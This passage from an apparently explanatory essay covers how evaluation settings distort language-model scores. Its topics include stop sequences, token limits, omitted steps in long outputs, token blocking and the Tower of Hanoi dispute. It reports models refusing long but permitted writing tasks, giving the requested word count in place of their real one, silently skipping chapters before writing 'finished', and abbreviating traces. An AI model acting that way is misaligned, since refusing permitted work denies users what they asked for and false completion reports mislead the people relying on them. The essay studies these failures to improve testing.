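The new cut also could not restore text that the models had never generated. In about 10% of cases, the reference answer had a decimal point and the output was correct up to that point. Many other outputs ended in a number that the software might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. Hugging Face also had no correct version to switch to, because the harness closely followed the benchmark's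 official code. It withdrew DROP until someone wrote a new version.

### GSM8K and the colon before a calculation

GSM8K, one of the other benchmarks added with DROP, consists of grade-school word problems. The model explains its steps and then writes the final answer after four hash marks. The leaderboard's harness had three stop sequences for it: ":", "Question:" and "Question". The two longer ones seem meant to prevent run-on output, though "Question" alone would have been enough. The colon caused the trouble because it ended the output as soon as the model wrote one, even if the model hadn't yet reached its final answer.

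A user's forum post, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, shows one output with and without the stop sequence. The problem asks for the average of three typing speeds. The model works out the third speed, 52 + 5 = 57, and then writes "To find the average, we add the three speeds and divide by 3". The next character is a colon, and the stop sequence ends the output there, before the model calculates the average, so the output has no final answer and counts as wrong. Without the stop sequence, the model continues with (47 + 52 + 57) / 3 = 156 / 3 = 52 and ends with "#### 52", which is correct.

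In 2024, ArkaAbacus reported in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight* that the fault particularly affected models based on Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models. In one problem, Greg wants four cups of jello for each of 30 children, and a $1.25 box makes ten cups. He needs twelve boxes, which cost $15. The output from Llama-3-70B-Instruct breaks off after "First, find out how many jello cups Greg needs", before the model has written any numbers.

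Removing the colon from the list changed the scores as follows. The last column compares the gain with the original error rate.

| Model | With ":" | Without ":" | Gain in points | Errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% | 5.1 | 36% |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% | 21.1 | 66% |

About two thirds of Smaug's apparent errors came from the test set-up. These figures come from an interested party, since the corrected code was in the repository of Abacus.AI, which made Smaug. But the public code shows the cause, and the harness's developers had already changed the setting in their newer version.

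### Does the same set-up treat all models alike?

The leaderboard's maintainers replied that they knew about the problem and that it mostly affected models that write more. They had frozen the harness a year earlier to evaluate every model "in exactly the same setup". In their experience this helped on some tasks and hurt on others, "so the overall ranking should be fair".

The unequal gains count against that conclusion. The rule was the same for both models, but its effect depended on how often each model wrote a colon before finishing. Llama-3-70B-Instruct led Smaug by 18 points when the colon was a stop sequence and by 2 points when it wasn't, so stopping at colons accounted for most of the measured difference.

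After DROP was withdrawn, the leaderboard had six benchmarks, so the colon lowered Smaug's average by about 3.5 points and Llama's by less than 1. To offset this difference, some other setting would have had to favour Smaug by about 2.7 points on average. The other five benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, which the harness scored from the probabilities of the given options, so stop sequences did not affect them. Some unrelated flaw might have helped Smaug by the right amount, but there is no reason to expect one.

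Reproducibility is a stronger argument for freezing the harness. Replying to the earlier post, the maintainers said they used the original code "with the good and less good" so that anyone could repeat their results. They also said they lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models. Rerunning only the models whose makers complained would have mixed scores from two different tests in one ranking. The maintainers were already working on an updated leaderboard.

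New versions can also introduce faults. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, version 0.4.0 of the harness sometimes cut outputs too early because of a bug in how it handled stop sequences, which version 0.4.1 fixed. Version 0.4.2 changed how the harness found answers in the text, and the Orca 2 model's score on one set of reasoning tasks rose from 0% to 42%. A ranking that mixed these versions would have been hard to interpret.

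The fix that Hugging Face proposed for DROP is easy to get wrong. In the harness's configuration files, "\n" in double quotes stands for a line break, but EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that in single quotes it means two characters, a backslash and the letter n. Models rarely write those characters in prose, so the stop sequence would almost never take effect and the run-on output would return.

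Where the cost allows, a safer approach is to let the model finish, save the complete text, and cut it afterwards. If the cut is wrong, the tester can choose another without running the model again. Hugging Face could repair DROP in this way only for outputs that had run on too long.

### Token limits and other settings in mathematics tests

Another setting, the token limit, matters more with reasoning models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems: AIME'24 (30 competition problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). They allowed 32,768 tokens for each output unless they were testing a particular setting.

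The researchers varied the token limit for three of the models and found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems with long solutions. The size of the effect depended on the model and the problem set. In earlier papers on such models, two groups had tested theirs with a limit of about 3,000 tokens, while most others had allowed 32,768. Differences between these published scores therefore partly reflect different token limits.

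Truncation does not explain every failure of a long output, though. Outputs that came close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, which the researchers attribute to the limit. But among outputs that ended well before it, the longer ones were also wrong more often, particularly beyond 10,000 tokens. Harder problems probably lead to longer attempts and more mistakes. A higher limit would let a model finish some of the cut-off attempts, but many of those would still be wrong. The only way to find out how many is to rerun them. (Token limits also play a part in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.)

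The researchers also presented problems in three ways: with a mathematics prompt in the model's chat template, with the template alone, and with neither. A chat template uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models did best with both and lost accuracy without the template. Some base models may do better without it. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, testers using the EleutherAI harness have to switch the template on themselves, which is easy to forget.

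Varying the temperature changed scores by up to 15%. Varying top-p, a second randomness setting that excludes the least probable tokens, changed them by up to 8%, as did running the same test on different computer clusters. These are the largest differences among many combinations, so a typical change would be smaller. AIME'24 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points, and changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the smaller test sets. Switching evaluation software made no difference to one model's score and changed another's by 4.5 points, little more than the value of one problem.

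On a test this small, chance differences in scores can be mistaken for progress. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% over the model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran ten repetitions under standard conditions, the first OpenRS model scored 28.9% on AIME'24 and the starting model 28.7%. Chance cannot explain the GSM8K incident, because Smaug's gain of 21.1 points corresponds to nearly 280 of the 1,319 test problems.

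Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p that work best for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. They also advise allowing enough tokens and using the right template. The frozen leaderboard did nearly the opposite, giving every model the same settings whether they suited it or not. Tuning can also make comparisons unfair, because a team can spend more effort on its own model than on its rivals. Still, settings that cut off a model's answers are worse for measuring what it can do.

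### Stop sequences on current reasoning models

A stop sequence could also appear in a reasoning model's chain of thought. Some services avoid this issue by refusing stop sequences. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, states in its reference that the setting does not work with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 rejects the setting but the older GPT-4o accepts it. OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, appears to lack the setting entirely. In *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*, a user reports getting the error message "Unknown parameter".

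In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on both the Responses API and the older Chat Completions API. They may not accept stop sequences even on the older API, since GPT-5.4 runs there too and doesn't accept them. A tester can check with a single request, and an outright rejection is much easier to notice than an answer cut off at a colon.

Anthropic accepts stop sequences for its Claude models, and the response includes the one that ended the output. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running open-weight models, also returns the matching string in a field, according to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?* With a record like this, the leaderboard's maintainers could have counted how many GSM8K outputs had ended at a colon.

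It is less clear whether stop sequences also apply to the reasoning. Anthropic's guide to stop reasons doesn't cover this case, but vLLM's source code strongly suggests that they do in vLLM. As the output grows, vLLM searches the new text for stop sequences and cuts it at a match. A separate component divides the text into reasoning and answer, and the documentation lists no exception for reasoning. If a colon is a stop sequence, a colon in the chain of thought would therefore probably end the whole output before the answer began.

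A user in the OpenAI forum thread *I’m getting “400 Unsupported parameter* guesses that OpenAI dropped the stop setting because a stop sequence can cut off a model's hidden reasoning before it answers. Suppose the stop sequence is "####", which precedes the answer in GSM8K. If the model reminds itself in its hidden reasoning to put "####" at the end, the output stops there and the user gets nothing. OpenAI may have had other reasons.

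Token limits apply to the reasoning as well. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* gives an example with a limit of 32,768 tokens, meant to cover both the reasoning and the final answer. The default in vLLM's Python settings is only 16 tokens, enough for about two lines of the six-number sum. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes a separate budget for reasoning. When the model has used it up, the software makes it write the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model should then answer with whatever it has worked out so far. But Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning*, found that a marker inserted this way does not always lead to a clean answer.

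Another vLLM setting, off by default, ends the output early when the same series of tokens repeats several times. This saves time if a model is stuck in a loop, but it can also cut off a correct execution trace, especially for a long procedure. Such a trace can contain identical lines, for example when an algorithm checks one pair after another and changes nothing. Numbering the lines would make exact repeats less likely.

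### Separating the reasoning from the answer

Evaluation software now usually removes a model's reasoning before scoring its answer. In July 2025, the EleutherAI harness gained an option to specify the marker that ends the reasoning (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026). Hugging Face's harness, lighteval, removes text between reasoning markers by default. NVIDIA's *Reasoning* describes a tool that does the same and logs statistics about the reasoning. Some services separate the reasoning from the answer themselves. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, for example, shows a response with one block for the thinking and another for the answer.

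All of these methods need a clear boundary between the reasoning and the answer. If the token limit cuts the output off during the reasoning, the closing marker is missing and there is no answer to score. In the vLLM forum thread *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a user asked a small Qwen model where a baseball final had taken place, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The reply contained reasoning and an empty answer field. The user reports the same result with every limit they tried, so the cause may be software that put the answer in the wrong field rather than truncation. A harness that scored only the answer field would mark the model wrong in either case.

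In a test of a long procedure, removing the reasoning also removes the execution trace if the model wrote out the steps only there. Testers who want to check the steps have to save the full output before removing the reasoning, if the service provides it, or ask the model to include the steps in its reply.

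## Evidence on omitted steps, and whether banning words prevents them

Stop sequences and token limits can cause missing lines, but models also end long outputs early, or leave out the middle, when nothing in the software forces them to. Zheng and colleagues banned "...", "Repeat" and "Continue" to prevent this, but they did not measure how often it happened.

### Refusals and partial attempts

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 26 models kept to a requested length. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, included open questions, summaries, reasoning problems and stories. Each task came with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 prompts. The models could write up to 65,536 tokens, or their own maximum if lower.

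The researchers report the length deviation,

$$LD = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

so a text half as long as requested has a deviation of −50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best on exact lengths. Its average deviation in English stayed within 7% for every target up to 4,096 words, but at 8,192 words it was −80%.

Refusals account for much of that drop. In what Zhang and colleagues call a direct refusal, the model declines and writes fewer than 100 words. One output from o3-mini reads "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a "refusal with attempt", the model announces that it cannot deliver the full length but still writes an outline or part of the text. For example, o1-mini declared that 8,192 words were too many for a single response and then began the story anyway. (Some answers to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle contain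 similar announcements.)

Both kinds were negligible up to 1,024 words, and at 4,096 words they still made up less than 5% of most models' outputs. At 8,192 words the average across models passed 10%, and o1-mini and o3-mini came close to 50%. The Llama models refused least.

A refusal is weak evidence of inability, since o3-mini had little trouble with 4,096 words. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the refusals are a side effect of OpenAI's safety training. But they also found refusals in a base model, so the tendency seems to come partly from the first stage of training. Under METR's guidelines, such a refusal would probably count as "laziness", a spurious failure.

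The models announced all of these omissions, and the researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". This search could flag a complete novel in which one character apologises to another, and it misses any output that stops early without comment. GPT-4o's results suggest that the second problem is large. Its English texts averaged 12% of the requested length at 8,192 words. Even if GPT-4o had announced a shortfall in half of its outputs, about the rate of the two worst models, and those outputs had contained no words, the other half would have averaged only 24% of the requested length without using any of the listed phrases.

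Asking the model whether it has finished doesn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues told models to add a word count at the end, most gave counts closer to the requested length than to the actual one. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number even when its text was a different length.

### From Chapter 10 to Chapter 40

Word counts are a rough measure of omission, because a short essay may still cover everything it needs to. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead asked for numbered parts, such as chapters, diary entries, the floors of a building or Python functions. They requested between 5 and 500 parts and ran each prompt five times. The prompts already prohibited "interruptions or omissions" and stopping before the last part, and asked for the word "finished" at the end.

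Models failed about half the time when the task called for up to 50 parts, and every model failed beyond 50. Out of 100 parts, GPT-4o mini wrote 7 on average, DeepSeek-V3 about 21, and LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long texts, 45. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote only about 10 of 100 parts at temperature 0, so random sampling was not the main cause. These are all older models, and the rates may be quite different for models from late 2026.

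Most of the missing parts were at the end, but sometimes a model left out the middle. In one printed example, a model wrote Chapters 1 to 10 of a story in order, skipped to Chapter 40 without noting the 29 missing chapters, and added "finished". A harness that checked only for the closing word would accept this output, but a script that checked the chapter numbers would find the gap.

To look for an explanation, He and colleagues examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. At every step, they averaged Qwen2.5-7B's attention to the requirements in the prompt. This average rose briefly at the start of each new section. In a diary task with 40 entries, it spiked unusually high around token 750, just before the model jumped to the last entry. The researchers describe the jump as a shortcut, in which the model focuses on how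 the sequence should end and writes that ending directly.

The timing alone doesn't establish that the spike caused the skip. To write "40", the model has to get the number from the prompt, so the extra attention may just be part of making the jump. A third factor, such as training on mostly short texts, could also produce both. He and colleagues call the traces correlational evidence. A causal test would change the attention directly, leave everything else alone, and count the skips.

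The printed story and the attention trace may also come from different runs. He and colleagues present the story as a failed answer to the diary prompt and criticise the model for writing the wrong kind of text. But the story opens with the title line that their story prompt supplies, whereas the diary prompt supplies a date.

To prevent such failures, the researchers changed the probabilities of the output tokens. When a section reaches its target length, their software strongly raises the probability of the next section's heading. It also blocks closing phrases such as "I hope these..." and blocks the end-of-sequence token until the last section. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 88 of 100 sections at temperature 0. The attention peaks also became regular, with one for each section. Because the software forced the headings, this suggests that starting a new section is enough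 to produce a peak, which fits the view that the peaks result from the model's progress through the text.

The method combines several changes, and the forced headings may explain most of the gain, so the result is not evidence that blocking phrases works. A tester could similarly force the line numbers in an execution trace. The model would then have to begin every line, but it could still write a wrong value or an empty phrase after the number.

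### When skipping a step does no harm

People who are good at algebra often skip steps. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and phi-3-mini, to do the same. In one example, the task is to solve A × B × x × C − D / F = 0 for x. The full solution takes four steps and moves one term or factor at a time. The short one moves D / F to the other side, then divides by A, B and C at once.

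The researchers first trained each model on solutions with a stated number of steps. Then they asked it to solve the same problems in fewer steps, kept the short solutions that gave the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained it again on the mixture. They did this five times. For the final test, they trained models on the last mixture without stating a number of steps. The table compares Llama 2 trained only on full solutions with Llama 2 trained on the last mixture. The algebra task used unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual ones, and the directions task was to work out which way someone faces after a series of turns.

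| Task | Average steps | Accuracy on familiar sizes | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with new symbols | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Adding long numbers | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.2% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Following directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

The models wrote fewer steps and lost almost no accuracy on problems of a familiar size. On harder problems they did as well or better, and longer training on full solutions alone did not produce the same gains. But the skipping worked because Liu and colleagues had selected for it. When they first asked Llama 2 to skip a single step in the algebra task, only 8% of its answers were right. Models trained only on full solutions also skipped steps on the harder problems without being asked, which lowered their accuracy.

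Some steps don't affect the answer. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, tested whether models could work out what a short program does without running it. Some of their programs contain such steps. In one example, only three of the six instructions affect the final value of a3, so a model asked for a3 can ignore the other three and still be right. If the task is to write out the execution trace, however, leaving them out is an error.

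Their sorting results show how a score can hide this difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo often gave the right result for well-known algorithms such as insertion sort, even with 40 numbers. On long lists, it stopped simulating the algorithm and just wrote the sorted list, which La Malfa and colleagues call a "lazy execution regime". With less common algorithms, it traced the expected steps but failed even on short lists. A tester who checked only the final list would conclude that the model executes insertion sort well, when it had probably not executed it.

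*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), which extends this work, describes the behaviour as solving the task correctly without following the prompt's instructions. Sorting makes this easy, because a model can sort a list without identifying which algorithm the prompt describes.

For programs that only add, subtract and copy values, most errors occurred when the model wrote the final result without a trace. For GPT-4, more than 95% of errors did. That figure does not measure how risky it is to leave out the trace, because GPT-4 may also have given many correct answers without one. Whether to write a trace was also left to the models, so the programs with and without one may have differed in difficulty.

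### Banning a word by instruction or by blocking its tokens

A tester who needs every step can ban the words that models use to abbreviate. A model may not follow a ban written in the prompt, but token blocking prevents the banned tokens from appearing, because the software sets their probability to zero before it picks the next token.

A tester who blocks a word has to list each of its forms, because "Repeat" and "repeat" are usually different tokens, and so are the versions with a space in front. Phrases are harder to block. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) blocks the last token of a banned string only if the preceding tokens match the rest of it, so a tester could ban "continue this process" and still allow a harmless "continue". The formula that He and colleagues print for their closing phrases has no such condition. Taken literally, it would turn a ban on "I hope these" into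 a ban on the words "I" and "hope" throughout the story.

A model can get around both kinds of ban by using synonyms. If it cannot write "Repeat", it can write "and so on" or "similarly for the remaining items". An instruction can prohibit abbreviation in general, and a capable model may understand what the tester wants. But a token filter matches only the strings on its list, and a list long enough to cover every way of abbreviating would also block many ordinary sentences.

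A model that is not allowed to write three dots may still skip the steps without them. The ban then removes the only sign that steps are missing, which leaves the tester worse off. A general prohibition on omissions doesn't guarantee a complete output either. He and colleagues included one in their prompts and still got incomplete outputs, but they did not run the same prompts without it, so it may have prevented some omissions.

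### What happened when software blocked a failed call

Gumaan's experiments directly compare an instruction with token blocking, although the banned text was very different from "Repeat". He studied agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as a calendar or a file editor. When a call fails, the agent software usually adds the call and the error message to the context and lets the model try again. Small models often repeat the call that just failed.

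He first measured this without letting the models act. Across six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, recording the failed call and its error message made the same call more likely. Among four candidate calls, its probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call in the context, and the error message made little difference.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls had almost no effect on the probability of the failed call. On average it multiplied the probability by about 1.07, and the confidence interval includes no change. Replacing the call in the context with a short description of the failure divided the probability by more than 500,000.

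Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 small office tasks, in up to six steps each. The middle column gives the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure.

| Set-up | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call stays in the context | 31% | 42% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Same, with token blocking | 8% | 42% |
| Short description replaces the failed call | 16% | 33% |
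| Software deletes the failed call and its error | 80% | 33% |

Token blocking clearly reduced exact repeats, but the model solved no more tasks. The instruction increased the number of solved tasks, for reasons Gumaan leaves open, but its effect on repeats was uncertain. On matched tasks, repeats fell by an estimated 17 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 44 to a rise of 12, so the instruction may have reduced repeats greatly or not at all.

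The blocked model sometimes wrote a near-copy of the failed call. In one task, the unblocked model tried to write a number to a file and made the same faulty call five times in a row. With blocking, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The new calls were not exact repeats, but they all failed. Gumaan also counted repeats in a way that ignores spacing and the order of arguments, and got the same rates. He concludes at one point that the model was not paraphrasing. But this method also counts a call with an extra argument as new, so the matching rates don't rule out near-copies. He doesn't report how common near-copies were.

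This supports the general worry that blocking a string doesn't remove the tendency behind it. If "Repeat" is banned, a model inclined to abbreviate may do so in other words, just as Qwen2.5-0.5B made the same mistake in a slightly different call.

The comparison has limits. Gumaan blocked long strings that the model had just written and that were still in its context, whereas "repeat" is a common word that a model might use without having seen it in the prompt. Repetition was also the fault in his experiments, but a long execution trace requires many similar lines, and the ban is meant to make the model write them. All his models were also tiny by current standards. Within each model family, the larger model was less likely to produce the failed call, and he did not test whether the effect disappears in models of the size most people use.

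The instruction result also applies only loosely here. Gumaan cites earlier studies in which naming something in a prompt made it more likely, even when the prompt prohibited it. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for the longest common subsequence names the forbidden phrases, so it could encourage them. GPT-4 produced a complete trace for that prompt, which suggests that any such effect was weak, but this is only one trace.

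### Asking for every line instead

A prompt can also describe the output the tester wants. In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues used a method called Chain of Simulation, which instructs the model to simulate a program one instruction at a time and write the program trace as it goes. The method doesn't depend on a list of forbidden words, and a tester can compare the trace with the program line by line.

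The method helped GPT-4 on the programs that add, subtract and copy values, including those with irrelevant instructions. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy on the same tests stayed the same or fell slightly. La Malfa and colleagues had found that LLaMA3 was better at straightforward simulation and GPT-4 at pattern matching, so LLaMA3 may already have been working through the instructions without the new prompt. Asking for every line is therefore not a safe default for all models, and a model can fail to follow that instruction, just as it can with the word ban.

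None of these experiments tests the ban on "Repeat" and "Continue" by itself. Gumaan banned failed calls, He and colleagues combined their blocked phrases with forced headings, and La Malfa and colleagues tested a demand for complete traces. A direct test would give a model the same inputs with four versions of one prompt: no ban, the ban as an instruction, the ban enforced by blocking tokens, and a demand that the model write every line. The tester would compare each output with a reference executor and count announced and silent omissions separately, because a ban could reduce announced omissions but increase silent ones.

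If the true share of outputs with an omission fell from 20% to 10%, such a test would need about 200 outputs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

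## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over reasoning and output length

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models by having them write out every move of a puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew, and the paper took this as evidence of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens or declined to write such long lists, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Any of these problems would also produce a score of zero.

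### The puzzles and the results

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The only way to free the largest disk is to move the other $n-1$ disks to the middle peg first. After moving the largest disk, the solver moves the others on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest possible number of moves, then

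$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

The researchers used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves restacking blocks in a given order.

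Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator replayed every move and accepted any legal solution, even one longer than necessary.

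On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and none of the 9-disk puzzles. It already failed at 8 disks at temperature 0, so random sampling was not the main cause. The models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which they failed. Beyond that they wrote fewer, although most of their token budget was unused.

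### Where the token limit binds

The prompt asked for each move as three numbers in brackets, so [1, 0, 2] means that disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a widely shared reply to the Apple paper, put the cost at 10 tokens per move. That gives the following totals:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
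| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The list for 12 disks fits in the budget, but the list for 13 does not. The budget also has to cover the thinking, so a model that writes the whole list while thinking and again in its answer runs out at 12 disks. Claude's limit may be lower. In *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each move as a short sentence, which took about 13 tokens for most models but 25 for Claude. If Claude also needs twice as many tokens for the bracketed format, even a single list for 12 disks is too long.

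None of this explains the failures at 8 disks, where the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. With 10 disks, it came around move 100. At 10 tokens per move, the models had written only about 500 to 1,000 tokens of the list by then. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested only the Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens, found no truncated outputs and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure. The critics were right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from their revised paper.

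### A reply that began as a joke

Lawsen first argued that the budget also explained the failures at 7 and 8 disks. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. If a model rewrote the growing list after every move, 7 disks would take about 81,000 tokens. But readers pointed out that models don't do this with large puzzles and go straight to the final list. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, argues instead that the models chose to stop early, and keeps the original conclusion.

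According to a note in the comment, the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen says the piece was meant as "obvious satire" and adds "I'd messed up". The Decoder, a news site, reports that Lawsen called it a joke full of errors and found its spread "kind of scary". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, used this against the Apple paper's opponents, dismissing the comment as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The comment's objections could still be valid, though, and at least one led to a change in the Apple paper.

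### Lists that stop early

The evidence that models chose to stop comes from someone who reran the puzzle and posted the outputs on Twitter. Lawsen quotes one: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The model announces the omission here, and this would probably count as "laziness" under METR's guidelines, like the refusals in the long-writing tests. A single quotation doesn't show how often models stopped this way.

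The early wrong moves suggest it was not the whole explanation, since an illegal move is an error and not an abbreviation. But a model inclined to cut the task short may also think and check less before it writes the list, which would fit the drop in thinking tokens.

The scoring software could also have hidden some announcements. Before checking a list, it deleted comments, meaning any text after a "#". If a model had written "# the pattern continues" at the end of a partial list, the software would have deleted the notice, leaving only an incomplete list. The researchers also filtered out samples that did not follow the requested format. That may have removed some outputs in which a model described the method instead of listing the moves, so we cannot tell from the published results how common such outputs were.

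An early stop and a wrong move can also occur in the same output. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the 7-disk puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 was illegal. More invalid moves followed, and line 63 of the output stated that all the disks had reached the last peg.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

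Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure, even if the model had recognised that the task was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these sizes. They argue that their finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 crossings to solve, so neither a token limit nor reluctance to write a long list can explain failure at that size.

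Not every model of the time had this weakness. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, a version that the models the Apple team tested had mostly failed to solve. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

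The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds. One pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. This takes 197 crossings, nearly all of them alike. Gemini's success shows that a model can write a long, repetitive list without abbreviating it, at least when each step is this simple.

### Supplying the algorithm, or asking for a program

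In a separate experiment, Shojaee and colleagues used a prompt that also included pseudocode for the recursive Tower of Hanoi method described above. They expected carrying out a given method to be easier than finding one, but accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

One objection was that the models had already learned this famous method, so the pseudocode added nothing new. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and again saw no improvement. But the pseudocode for that puzzle is a search, which tries moves one by one and backtracks from dead ends. A model that received it still had to find the solution, so the experiment did not test whether models can follow a known series of steps.

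The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, but it is hard to execute by hand. To move 8 disks, the model has to pause that task to move 7, pause that one to move 6, and so on, and later return to the right place in each. Zheng and colleagues had removed the need for this bookkeeping with GPT-4 by writing explicit jumps between numbered steps. The required answer also contains only the moves, so unless the model writes down the disk positions while thinking, it has to work them out from all the earlier moves.

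A simpler rule produces the same solution. On every other move, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg further in a fixed direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. In between, it makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. A prompt with this rule and a full record of the pegs after each move would test execution better. The Apple experiment shows that one kind of pseudocode didn't help these models, which is a much weaker finding than that they cannot follow an algorithm.

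Lawsen changed the task differently, by asking for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a reliable success rate. Listing every move would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

This result shows that the models could state a method for 15 disks. It doesn't show that they could have carried it out, because the program is the same few lines for 3 disks as for 15. It is also a standard textbook example, which a model can recall from training. (Later experiments separate planning from execution more directly.)

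Lawrence Chan of METR, who wrote *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, also pointed out that models can write such a program. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. Asking for a program is good elicitation if the aim is to find out whether an AI system can solve the puzzle, but it changes the task if the aim is to find out whether a model can carry out a long procedure in writing.

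### Asking for a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the role of output length by splitting the Tower of Hanoi into short requests. In each request, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the current position and wrote a fixed number of moves. The next request started from the resulting position. This resembles the skip-to-state method of Jojic and colleagues. Each answer was short, so the model did not need to stop for lack of space, but it still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more.

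Splitting the solution into short requests does not reduce the total number of moves, however. With 8 disks, the model still had to make at least 255 legal moves without an error, so a small error rate per move could account for the failures. Voting on each move is one way to reduce such errors. The researchers attribute the failures to the complexity of the puzzle itself, but their results fit either explanation.

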